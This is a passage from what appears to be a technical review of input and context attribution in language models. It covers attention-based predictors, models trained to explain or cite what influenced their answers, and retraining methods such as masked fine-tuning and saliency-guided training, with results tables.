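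On Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 scored a new output in less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of one backward pass. These figures include recomputing the attention weights, which is often necessary because fast implementations of attention do not store them. AT2 can be faster than a forward pass because it starts from internal states saved while the model was writing its response, and needs only the attention between the response and the sources.

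A more practical test used the scores to shorten the context. Each HotpotQA question needs two passages, and the prompt also contains passages that only look relevant. The model answered once with all the passages, AT2 scored them, and the model answered again with only the highest-scoring ones. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by a surrogate fitted with 32 runs.

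The result shows that the scores are useful, but it is weaker evidence that they are faithful. Removing a distracting passage can improve an answer whether or not the scores correctly describe what the model used the first time. For this test, AT2 had learned its coefficients from HotpotQA's training questions, so the improvement might be smaller on an unfamiliar task.

### Later tests on other targets

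A later comparison in *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) tests AT2 on a different question, namely which earlier turns a statement came from in a long conversation where the assistant also calls external tools. In one conversation, an airline's assistant promises a full refund from travel insurance. The promise depends on the customer's stated health reason and on an insurance record retrieved many turns earlier, but a single round of attribution gives its highest score to a message confirming the cancellation.

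The table compares AT2 with average attention when each scores all earlier turns at once. Source recall is the percentage of original sources, such as the customer's own messages, that a method finds. Edge F1 measures how well a method identifies which turns depend on which, and both missed and false links lower it.

| Reading model and dataset | Source recall: attention | Source recall: AT2 | Edge F1: attention | Edge F1: AT2 |
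|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConFETTI | 34.6 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TauBench | 18.6 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ConFETTI | 34.6 | 44.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TauBench | 16.0 | 23.3 | 20.6 | 19.1 |

AT2 found more of the original sources in every row, but was no better at recovering the links. AttnTrace, which combines attention from repeated runs on random parts of the context, found even more sources but did worse on the links. Repeating the attribution for each intermediate turn, much as CAGE does for reasoning steps, helped far more than changing the scoring method. On TauBench, it raised source recall for attention and AT2 from 18% to 87% on average. With repeated attribution, AT2 scored higher than average attention on edge F1 for Qwen (62.8 vs. 55.0) but lower for Llama (40.3 vs. 52.5).

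These results do not contradict the earlier ones, because they use a different reference. Language models decided which turns each statement came from, people checked a sample, and nobody measured the effect of removing a turn. GPT-4.1 had also written the assistant's side of the TauBench conversations, so the attention weights came from a model reading text it had not written. AT2's coefficients predict removal effects well, which is different from identifying where a person would look for the information.

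### Accurate for which target?

A predictor can be perfect for one kind of removal effect and wrong for another. In the bridge example, a predictor trained on leave-one-out effects learns 0, 0, 0, and one trained by least squares on random subsets learns 2, 2, 0. The table gives each predictor's average squared error on both kinds of removal. For random subsets, the error is measured after adding the constant that minimizes it for each predictor.

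| Scores learned | Error on single removals | Error on random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 2.67 | 1 |

Each predictor is more accurate than the other on the removals it was trained on. Neither predictor's output shows that A alone or B alone is enough for the answer. More training examples cannot help, because both predictors have already learned their targets exactly.

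AT2 is in the same group as the predictor trained on random subsets, but its reliance on attention limits it further. If the heads it weights most heavily attend equally to A and B, its scores are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 0, which gives the highest correlation any scores can reach here. If those heads attend only to whichever sentence comes first, B scores zero and the correlation falls. AT2 uses attention weights from a single run with both sentences present, so it has no information about whether the model would use B if A were missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights leave out interactions between tokens.

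A predictor could reveal the duplication if it estimated both the effect of deleting each source from the full context and the effect of supplying that source alone. Training it would require both kinds of removal, but each new attribution would still take little compute. The predictor would still miss some redundancy, because when any two of three sentences are enough to produce the output, both effects would be zero for each sentence.

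Another option is to train the predictor on which sentences support the answer instead of on removal effects. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, create such training data by choosing sentences from Wikipedia and asking a 70-billion-parameter Llama to write a question and answer that those sentences support. The chosen sentences become the correct labels, and similar articles serve as distractors. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on about a million of these examples reached an F1 of 78.2 at finding the supporting sentences in HotpotQA, compared with 52.5 for the 70-billion-parameter model without special training. On CoQA, a dataset of questions asked in conversation, the larger model was still better (79.8 to 74.8).

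A predictor trained this way should mark both A and B as support and leave out C, which is what someone checking the date needs. It would mark the same sentences if the model had recalled the date from memory, because the predictor's inputs are only the question, the answer and the text. Duplicates can also cause errors in its training data. If the question came from A and a distractor article happened to contain B, B would be labeled irrelevant. Radevski and colleagues expect such overlaps to be rare in Wikipedia, but the overlaps may be more common in documents retrieved for a single query.

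## Training language models to report what influenced them

The predictor that Radevski and colleagues trained would mark the same sentences whichever model wrote the answer. A language model that explains its own answer could in principle do better, because it can repeat the computation behind that answer. But ordinary training does not compare a model's explanation with the effects of removing text. Several groups have therefore measured those effects and used them to train language models, as either labels or rewards. AT2 also learns from such measurements, but it outputs numbers, while these language models give their attributions in words or citations.

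### Predicting the answer without a hint

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They call the model whose answers need explaining the target, and the model they train to describe those answers the explainer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add a hint to each question that names one of the four options at random, such as "The answer is B", and record the target's most likely answer.
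2. Remove the hint and record the answer again.
3. Write the outcome as a sentence, which states whether the answer would change and gives the letter the target chooses without the hint.
4. Show the explainer the question with its hint, ask how the answer would change without the hint, and fine-tune the explainer to write the sentence from step 3.

The training set had about 12,600 questions and the test set had 1,400. The table gives results in per cent, with Qwen3-8B as the target model. An exact match requires the explainer to get both parts of the sentence right.

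| Explainer | Exact match | Whether the answer changes (macro-F1) | Letter without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although removing it changed the answer to two thirds of the test questions. Training clearly helped, but the 8.9% given for the untrained model's fully correct explanations may be too low. The answer stayed the same for the other third of the questions, and the untrained model gave the right letter for 96.4% of those. Even if all the changes it predicted were among these questions, about 24% of its explanations should have been fully correct.

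This task is easier than ordinary attribution in one respect, because the question specifies which text to consider and the explainer never has to find an influential sentence in a document. All the hints for a given target also follow a single template.

### Privileged access

Li and colleagues put forward a privileged access hypothesis: a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. Qwen's lead over Llama fits this hypothesis, but Qwen might simply be the better explainer. To check, they also trained both models to explain Llama. These are the exact-match rates in per cent:

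| Target | Qwen3-8B explains | Llama-3.1-8B explains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 63.8 |

Each model explains itself better than the other model does, so a difference in general ability cannot account for the result. However, the advantage may not depend on information about how the hint affected the answer. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer to 67% of all the questions. Since the hints were random, about a quarter would have matched the answer Qwen was going to give anyway, so Qwen must have followed roughly nine in ten of the others. An explainer could therefore do well by answering the question as if there were no hint, and predicting a change unless that answer matches the hint. Qwen has an advantage in doing this for itself because it has the same knowledge and makes the same mistakes as the target.

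Llama is a better test of whether a model can detect when a hint matters, because its hint was weaker ("The answer to the previous, unrelated question was B"). By the same arithmetic, Llama followed only about half of the hints that conflicted with its own answer. Llama scored 74.2 at predicting whether its answer would change, and Qwen scored 71.3 at predicting the same thing about Llama. The gap was wider for predicting the letter (75.3 to 67.8), so much of Llama's advantage seems to come from predicting its own answers more accurately.

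The advantage may also depend on the explainer being similar to the model it explains, rather than being the same model. Li and colleagues trained explainers to describe what individual features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, described these features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, while Qwen3-8B did worse.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested more varied questions and found no sign of privileged access. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts, edited the prompts, and measured how often the behaviour recurred. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

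They turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change a given behaviour. The answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and no if by at most 15. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about themselves and about each other. For both targets, the other model did as well as the target itself. The format may partly explain why this result differs from that of the hint experiment. Here the explainer sees the target's full response and only has to answer yes or no, so being able to reproduce the target's answers helps it less.

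The training still improved both Qwen3-8B and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on hint questions, which were not part of their training. But they did not clearly beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the transcript. The Qwen models may therefore have learned which features of a prompt tend to matter to language models in general.

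Training on free-form explanations worked less well, though such explanations could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to ask about. The large Qwen model's accuracy at attributing its answers to hints rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. On new cases, the trained explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

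Evidence from models without explanation training is also mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that outside models predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from explanations by models of other families, even stronger ones. Some models may have had this advantage because they could see their own reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out reasoning first, had it too. However, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models estimate their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they estimate that of other models.

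### When training changes the model

"Self-explanation" is a loose term for the experiment by Li and colleagues. They train a copy of Qwen3-8B to explain the original model, which stays frozen, using labels that describe the original's behaviour. A user who asks the copy why it gave an answer wants an explanation of the copy's own behaviour, which may differ from the original's because fine-tuning can change how the copy answers questions.

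Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied which of the two models such explanations describe. They trained Qwen3-8B to minimise

−log p(explanation) + λ × KL(original's answers ‖ current answers)

The first term rewards the model for reproducing the explanation given in the training data. The second term uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to penalise the model for changing its answers to ordinary questions. The constant λ sets the size of that penalty.

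Without the penalty, the trained model's explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own. Adding the penalty reversed this, even though no training label described the trained model's behaviour. The table shows how often the explanations matched the trained model's behaviour in cases where the two models behaved differently.

| Text whose removal the model must explain | Share matching its current behaviour |
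|---|---|
| A hint in an MMLU question | 79% |
| An instruction that presents a Reddit story in the first or third person | 82% |
| A statement of the user's role, in requests the model may refuse | 63% |

Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which agreed with explanations of Qwen's in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, although their accuracy about Qwen fell from 88% to 69%. This suggests that training taught Qwen to work out its own answers and not just copy the labels. Random errors in the labels did more damage, and the effect disappeared when only 60% of the labels matched the model's current behaviour.

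These results make the frozen target less of a problem, at least when the penalty keeps the model's behaviour fairly stable. They do not show that a model can report on other kinds of influence, because Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single task with one kind of removable text.

### Naming the most influential word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to find the influential text themselves. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a family of instruction-following models based on Llama 2. The models classified tweets by sentiment and news items by topic, and judged whether one sentence follows from another.

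To make the training labels, they replaced each word of an input x in turn with "[REDACTED]" and measured the fall in the probability of the model's own prediction ŷ:

influence of word w = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w redacted)

This is leave-one-out with a placeholder instead of a deletion. The word with the largest influence became the basis for three styles of explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the most influential word might be "hate":

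- **Attribution:** the model names the word "hate".
- **Redaction:** the model rewrites the sentence as "I [REDACTED] waking up early."
- **Counterfactual:** the model changes the word so that its prediction will flip, as in "I love waking up early."

Doi and colleagues trained a separate model for each style and task, on 50,000 explanations mixed with 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. To test an explanation, they edited the input as it indicated and ran the classification again. An explanation counted as faithful if the prediction changed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of faithful explanations before and after training was:

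| Style | Tweet sentiment | Sentence inference | News topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Redaction | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| Counterfactual | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Across both model sizes, 15 of the 18 combinations of style and task improved. Training the models on the correct classifications instead of explanations gave little or no improvement in most cases.

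The attribution scores look low, but the training labels themselves do not score much higher. On tweets, redacting the most influential word flipped the 13-billion-parameter model's prediction only 30.4% of the time. With two possible classes, no other single word could do better, so the maximum score is 0.304, and 0.255 is close to it. Like other tests based on single removals, this one marks every one-word explanation as wrong when the evidence is duplicated.

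Some of the improvement carried over to conditions outside the training. When the prompt allowed any number of words, the share of faithful attributions for tweets rose from 0.234 to 0.435. A model trained to name influential words in tweets also improved by 0.072 on sentence inference and 0.044 on news topics. The other two styles, redacting and replacing words, did not transfer reliably to new tasks. Training in one style often improved the others, so a model trained to name influential words also became better at redacting or replacing them.

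The models may have learned a fixed trick, such as always naming an emotional word. Doi and colleagues note that the model trained on tweets often named words such as "hate" and "not" in tweets, but named "Iraq" and "Google" in news items. This rules out the simplest trick, but a careful reader might choose the same words without knowing anything about the model. The study did not train one model to explain another, so it cannot show whether the models drew on privileged access to their own workings or on a general sense of which words matter.

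### Rewarding citations by their removal effects

In a long document, a citation is often more useful than a single word. SelfCite, a method that Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, propose, trains a model to cite numbered sentences after each statement it writes. For a statement r, a context C and a set of cited sentences E, the reward is the sum of two quantities:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

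hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

These are comprehensiveness and sufficiency in log-probabilities, with the sign of sufficiency reversed so that higher is better for both. When they are added, the term for the full context cancels:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

In the bridge example, possible citations get these rewards:

| Cited sentences | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
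| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| A and B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Because the reward applies to a set of sentences, it can capture the joint effect of A and B, which leave-one-out cannot. But adding an irrelevant sentence does not lower the reward, as the last row shows. If the model had already learned the date in training, every reward would be zero, so the example would provide no training signal about which sentences to cite.

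Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to write citations. They used the reward for best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates ten citations for each statement and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. To avoid this extra computation for every answer, they also used the reward to create training data for SimPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one response over another. The preferred responses had the best-of-N citations, and the rejected ones had the same statements with the model's original citations. The training needed only 2,000 pairs of documents and questions.

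Best-of-N citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until both versions cited the same number of sentences. On HotpotQA, training with this correction raised citation F1 from 64.1 to 71.5. Without it, F1 fell to 60.5 and the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens.

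The main test was LongBench-Cite, which has five datasets of questions and summaries based on long documents. These are the average citation F1 scores:

| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 68.9 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| LongCite-8B with best-of-N | 77.5 |
| LongCite-8B with SimPO | 77.9 |
| LongCite-8B with SimPO, then best-of-N | 79.1 |
| Claude Citations, a commercial service | 81.3 |

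The method also worked without training data annotated by people or stronger models. Chuang and colleagues used ContextCite to add citations to about 11,000 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses and fine-tuned the model on them. The fine-tuned model's F1 was 65.7, and adding SimPO and best-of-N raised it to 71.5.

### Better support or truer causes?

SelfCite's reward measures contributive attribution, and Chuang and colleagues describe the method as teaching a model to perform it. But the F1 scores measure corroborative attribution, because GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement, not whether they had caused it. The gains are therefore good evidence that SelfCite produces better supporting citations, but only indirect evidence that the trained model reports causes more accurately. Likewise, SelfCite's lead over ContextCite does not show that it is better at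 finding causes.

For best-of-N, the claim that citations identify causes is partly true by construction, because the program selects the citation with the largest measured effect. A model trained with SimPO writes its citations without measuring their effects. Testing whether those citations identify causes would require computing the drop and hold for them on new questions, or changing a cited fact and checking whether the answer changes to match.

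The improvement in F1 shows that the sentences with large removal effects were often the ones that supported the statement. This is expected when a model has to take its answer from a long document it has never seen. The overlap should be weaker when the model already knows the answer, because it can attach a supporting citation to a statement it would have made anyway.

Most other systems that train models to cite do not use removal effects. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) replace the embedding of each citation marker with the average embedding of the words in the cited document, so that the marker carries some of the document's content. After training on synthetic examples with citations, the model had an average citation F1 of 53.2 on three question-answering datasets, compared with 50.3 for the best earlier system, again with a model judging support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) rewards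 citations that a judge model rates as supporting the statement, and *ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a model for finding the paper that a scientific author cited in a given passage. These training signals would be the same if the model had written its answer from memory.

Training can greatly improve the properties that the reward measures, but it may not improve others. *RSAT* (2026) trains small models to cite cells in tables, with separate rewards for valid citations, citing few cells, and faithfulness. Without the faithfulness reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117. The model still cited real cells in the correct format, but it chose them almost at random.

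## Training the model itself so that attributions hold

Removing text is a questionable way to test a model that was not trained on inputs with gaps, and gradients are poor predictors of the effects of removal when the model is far from linear. Both problems lie in the model being explained, so a better predictor or a more accurate self-report cannot fix them. Some researchers therefore retrain the model. They either train it on inputs with missing tokens, so that removing text becomes a valid test, or add a term to the training loss that brings its gradients closer to the effects of removal. The attributions then describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

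### Masked fine-tuning

Hase and colleagues proposed including inputs with missing tokens in training. They tested this by doubling each training batch, adding a copy of every input with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens kept. They chose those tokens at random because computing real explanations during training would take far too many runs. Test accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six text-classification datasets.

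Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking. They used masked language models, which learn in pretraining to fill in blanks marked by a mask token. Pretraining usually masks only 12% or 15% of the tokens, and a model is likely to forget the mask token during ordinary fine-tuning, whereas a removal test may mask anything up to the whole input. Their procedure has three stages:

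1. **Fine-tune the model.** Half of each batch stays intact, which preserves ordinary performance. For every example in the other half, the program draws a masking rate between 0 and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random.
2. **Check that masked inputs are familiar.** The program records the distribution of the model's internal activations on randomly masked validation examples. A statistical test then flags test inputs whose activations fall outside that distribution. Masking the most important tokens is not the same as masking at random, so the check uses inputs masked in the order each attribution method gives.
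3. **Measure faithfulness.** The program scores the tokens, masks the top 10%, scores the remaining tokens again, masks another 10%, and continues until nothing is left. A method is faithful to the extent that performance falls faster than it does when the order is random.

Scoring again after each round helps with duplicated evidence. In the bridge example, leave-one-out at first scores both sentences A and B zero. Once the program has masked A, B scores 4.

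They tested this on the 125-million- and 355-million-parameter versions of RoBERTa, a masked language model from 2019. On 16 classification datasets, masked fine-tuning did not reduce performance on intact inputs, but it took roughly twice as many passes over the data as ordinary fine-tuning. On two artificial tasks, training the larger model was unstable in up to three of five runs. When the researchers masked every token, models with masked fine-tuning did as well as a rule that always picks the most common class, which is the best result to expect without any words to read. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that.

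Masked fine-tuning also did best on the statistical check, as the only kind of training that consistently kept masked inputs within the familiar range. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar acknowledge that such a check can reveal unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that inputs are familiar.

### How much of the gap is sign

The table shows results for the smaller RoBERTa on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and bAbI-2, an artificial question-answering task. Each figure is the average difference in performance, in percentage points, between masking tokens in random order and masking them in the order of their scores. A signed score shows whether a token supports or opposes the output, while an unsigned score shows only the size of its effect.

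| Method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, unsigned | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Beam search builds a masking order, keeping the most damaging partial orders at each step. It optimises the measure the table reports, so its first place is unsurprising.

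On SST2, leave-one-out scores four times as high as the plain gradient, mostly because it uses the sign. Without the sign, it scores 16.6, only 4.4 points above the gradient. A method that immediately reduced the model to its fully masked accuracy would score about 30. Signed methods can score higher because they mask the words that support the right answer and leave the words that support the wrong one, so the model switches to the wrong class.

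Madsen, Reddy and Chandar conclude that methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful. Among the signed methods, leave-one-out beats Integrated Gradients by 20 points on SST2, but the two are tied on bAbI-2.

None of these figures shows that masked fine-tuning made attributions more faithful, because that would require the same measurement on a model with ordinary fine-tuning. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did not take that measurement because masked inputs would be unfamiliar to the ordinary model, which would make the result invalid. They instead compared their results with a version of ROAR that retrains the model after each round of masking. When scores were scaled by the drop to fully masked performance, the plain gradient scored 40% on SST2 with masked fine-tuning and 26% with that version of ROAR. This comparison is weak, as they acknowledge, because ROAR tests different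 models and leaks information about the correct labels.

Planting the same shortcut in both models would avoid this problem, because the reference would not depend on how either model responds to masks.

### Masking throughout training

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar left text generators for future work. A standard generator learns to predict the next word from intact text, so it has no mask token. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter generator whose main training task is to restore masked tokens. It is a diffusion model that writes in blocks of 64 tokens. It can fill in the tokens within a block in any order and can read all earlier blocks.

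Masking needs to continue after pretraining. Instruction tuning for LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model, masked only the answer. Guide Labs also masked the user's prompt, so that when an analyst later masks part of a prompt, the model has already been trained on that kind of input.

Members of the team were first authors on the papers about masked fine-tuning and saliency-guided training, a method for improving gradients. Guide Labs offers Steerling-8B through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that this approach works.

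The paper defines attribution by removal, but it computes the scores with Integrated Gradients, using the mask token as the baseline:

φᵢ = (1/S) Σₛ (Tᵢ − M) · ∂ℓ/∂T, with the gradient taken at M + (s/S)(Tᵢ − M)

Here ℓ is the output's logit, Tᵢ is the embedding of token i, M is the embedding of the mask token, and s runs from 1 to S, the number of steps along the path.

### Agreement for one token and for several

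Leave-one-out scores a token by measuring the effect of masking it, so its scores match that effect whether or not the model was trained with masks. The paper's definition of inherent interpretability excludes such scores by requiring scores to predict the effect without running the model on the altered input. Agreement between scores and masking effects therefore depends on the Integrated Gradients formula, which does not specify what happens to the other tokens along the path.

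Suppose first that the other tokens keep their real values, so only token i changes. By completeness, its score then equals the effect of masking it, apart from a small error due to the finite number of steps. This holds for any model with a smooth output, so training with masks adds validity but doesn't improve the agreement between the score and the effect of masking. This method is also slow, because it takes S gradient computations to replace one extra run of the model.

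If all the tokens move together, a single path gives a score for every token in the prompt. These scores add up to the difference in the model's output between the real prompt and a fully masked one, but an individual score need not match the effect of masking that token. In the bridge example, moving one sentence at a time gives scores of 0, 0, 0, while moving them all together gives 2, 2, 0.

The model was trained on the states at the two ends of the path but not on those between them, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as made up of states the model was trained on. During training, the model receives either a token's embedding or the mask's, never a blend of the two. The blends cannot change the scores' total, but they do affect how it is divided when all the tokens move together.

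Masked training makes removing a group of sentences a fairer test, though it does not make the scores for single sentences add up to the correct score for the group. An analyst can mask A and B together, run the model once, and have more reason to trust the measured fall of 4 than with an ordinary generator.

When Steerling-8B's outputs are attributed to concepts rather than tokens, the scores for a group add up to exactly the effect of deleting that group. Near its output, the model represents text as a sum of contributions from concepts, some with human-readable names, plus a remainder. The output's logit is the sum of these parts' contributions to it, so deleting any set of concept contributions at that point changes the logit by exactly their total. Tokens interact in the many earlier layers, so their effects do not add up in this way.

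Masking text also differs from deleting it. In "The bridge opened in 1932", masking the date leaves a visible blank, which the model has been trained to fill in. If the context includes another sentence that indicates the date, the model can probably recover it from there. Masking therefore measures what the model loses when a word is unknown, while deleting the sentence also removes any sign that it was there. An analyst who wants to know what would happen without a document still needs to delete it, and training on masks does not guarantee that deletion gives a valid measurement.

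The paper gives little evidence for Steerling's input attribution. It includes one worked example, which shades prompt tokens by their scores, and all four of its interpretability metrics concern concepts. It does not report how closely the token scores match the effects of masking one token or several, so its own condition of agreement remains untested for input attribution.

### The cost in capability

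Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Among older open models, it scored slightly better than Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but worse than Llama 3 8B (60.0%), LLaDA 8B (61.8%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Madsen and colleagues point out that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so interpretability alone does not explain the gap. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA and 55.4% for Llama 3.

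The paper's central claim is that interpretability carries a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases. To support this, it compares models with and without the concept component, for both ordinary generators and diffusion models. This comparison isolates the penalty from that component, but not from training on masked text instead of next-word prediction. Input attribution depends on the masked training, so the penalty for input attribution is still unknown.

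The training run shows that too much masking can be harmful. During pretraining, the typical share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80%. The model's score on the MMLU exam questions began to fall when this share reached about 50%, and eventually dropped about a quarter below its peak. Madsen and colleagues then trained two copies of the final pretrained model on another 10 billion tokens. The MMLU score rose from 29.8% to 41.6% in the copy trained with masking rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, but fell to 28.0% in the copy trained with rates concentrated around 80%. Developers therefore have to balance getting the model used to heavily masked inputs against letting it learn from mostly intact text.

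### Training for more useful gradients

Saliency-guided training changes the model so that a small gradient is better evidence that a feature does not matter. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, repeat four steps for each batch:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to each input feature.
2. Make a copy X̃ of the input X, replacing the k features with the lowest gradients. In text, each low-ranked word gives way to the previous high-ranked word, so the length stays the same.
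3. Run the model on both versions.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce

loss = L(f(X), y) + λ × KL(f(X) ‖ f(X̃))

L is the ordinary loss for predicting the label y. The second term penalises differences between the model's outputs for X and X̃, and λ sets its weight. The model learns to keep its output steady when low-gradient features are removed.

This does not remove saturation. In the bridge example with k = 1, replacing any one sentence leaves the output unchanged, so the penalty is already zero and does not push the gradients away from zero.

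The experiments on text used a bidirectional LSTM, not a transformer. The table shows results for plain gradients. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Saliency-guided | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Comprehensiveness | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.056 |
| Film reviews | Sufficiency | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.294 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | Comprehensiveness | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
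| Fact checking (FEVER) | Sufficiency | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Sentence inference (e-SNLI) | Comprehensiveness | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| Sentence inference (e-SNLI) | Sufficiency | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.366 |

The gains are clear on film reviews but small on the other two datasets, where random scores had better sufficiency than gradients from either model. Part of the improvement may also be due to the choice of test, because the saliency-guided method trains the model to keep its output when low-gradient words are removed, and sufficiency measures almost the same thing. The ordinary model was not trained on inputs with missing words, so this is the kind of comparison that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar considered invalid.

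Results for transformers are less encouraging. Ismail and colleagues tested four architectures on ten artificial time-series datasets where they knew which features were informative. For a convolutional network, saliency-guided training raised the precision of plain gradients from 0.106 above random scores to 0.168 above. For a transformer, precision fell from 0.054 below random to 0.062 below. The precision of Integrated Gradients on the transformer also fell slightly, from 0.061 above random to 0.044 above.

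The method also slows training. On CIFAR-10, a small-image dataset, each pass over the data took 75 seconds instead of 24, and the model needed 124 passes instead of 118, so training took about 3.3 times as long in total. The method needs twice the memory.

Gradient regularisation acts on the gradients more directly, by adding a penalty on their size or on how quickly they change. A penalty on change makes sense because it limits the error of input times gradient. If the second derivative of f never exceeds K in size between the real input and the input with token i at zero, then

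|f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) − xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ| ≤ ½ K ‖xᵢ‖²

Reducing K therefore improves agreement for single removals. But language often requires interactions, which a nearly linear model cannot represent. In the bridge example,

f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither) = 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4

For any smooth f that gives these four values, the second derivative with respect to A and B averages −4 over the square whose corners are the four inputs. Training cannot remove this curvature without changing at least one of the four outputs. A penalty can smooth out needless fluctuations, but if it is too strong, the model can no longer represent that either sentence alone is enough.

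Other methods train models so that their attributions stay the same when the input changes slightly. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) describes 2019 work by Chen and colleagues that did this for Integrated Gradients. The attributions became more stable, and the models' predictions were about as robust as those of models given standard robust training, and sometimes more robust. However, stable attributions are not necessarily faithful, since a method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable.

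The closest example in a pretrained language model guides attention instead of gradients. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) fine-tuned BERT with an extra loss that pulls its attention towards words in the text that the TextRank algorithm had already picked as important. Across five datasets and four attribution methods, explanations of the resulting models were consistently more faithful than those of ordinary BERT. This is encouraging for classifiers, but it does not show that smoother gradients would help in a model that writes long answers.

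### Attributions of a different model

The main objection to all these methods is that someone who wants to know why an existing model wrote a sentence learns only why a retrained model would have written it. Hase and colleagues raise the same point about training on altered inputs.

This objection still applies when the two models are equally accurate. Suppose the original model reads the opening date only from sentence A, so that f = 4A. Masked training sometimes hides A, which rewards the model for using B as well, and the retrained model has f = 4 × min(A + B, 1). Both models answer "1932" when they see the full prompt. Leave-one-out gives scores of 4, 0, 0 for the original and 0, 0, 0 for the retrained model, and each set of scores is correct for its own model. A change like this is quite likely, because Madsen, Reddy and Chandar themselves observe that masked fine-tuning makes a model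 robust to missing information.

Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary post-hoc explanations have a similar weakness, since each describes only one of many equally accurate models that training could have produced. Their own method fixes the list of named concepts and defines "absent" before training, so attributions from different runs measure the same quantity. The results can still differ because the runs produce different weights.

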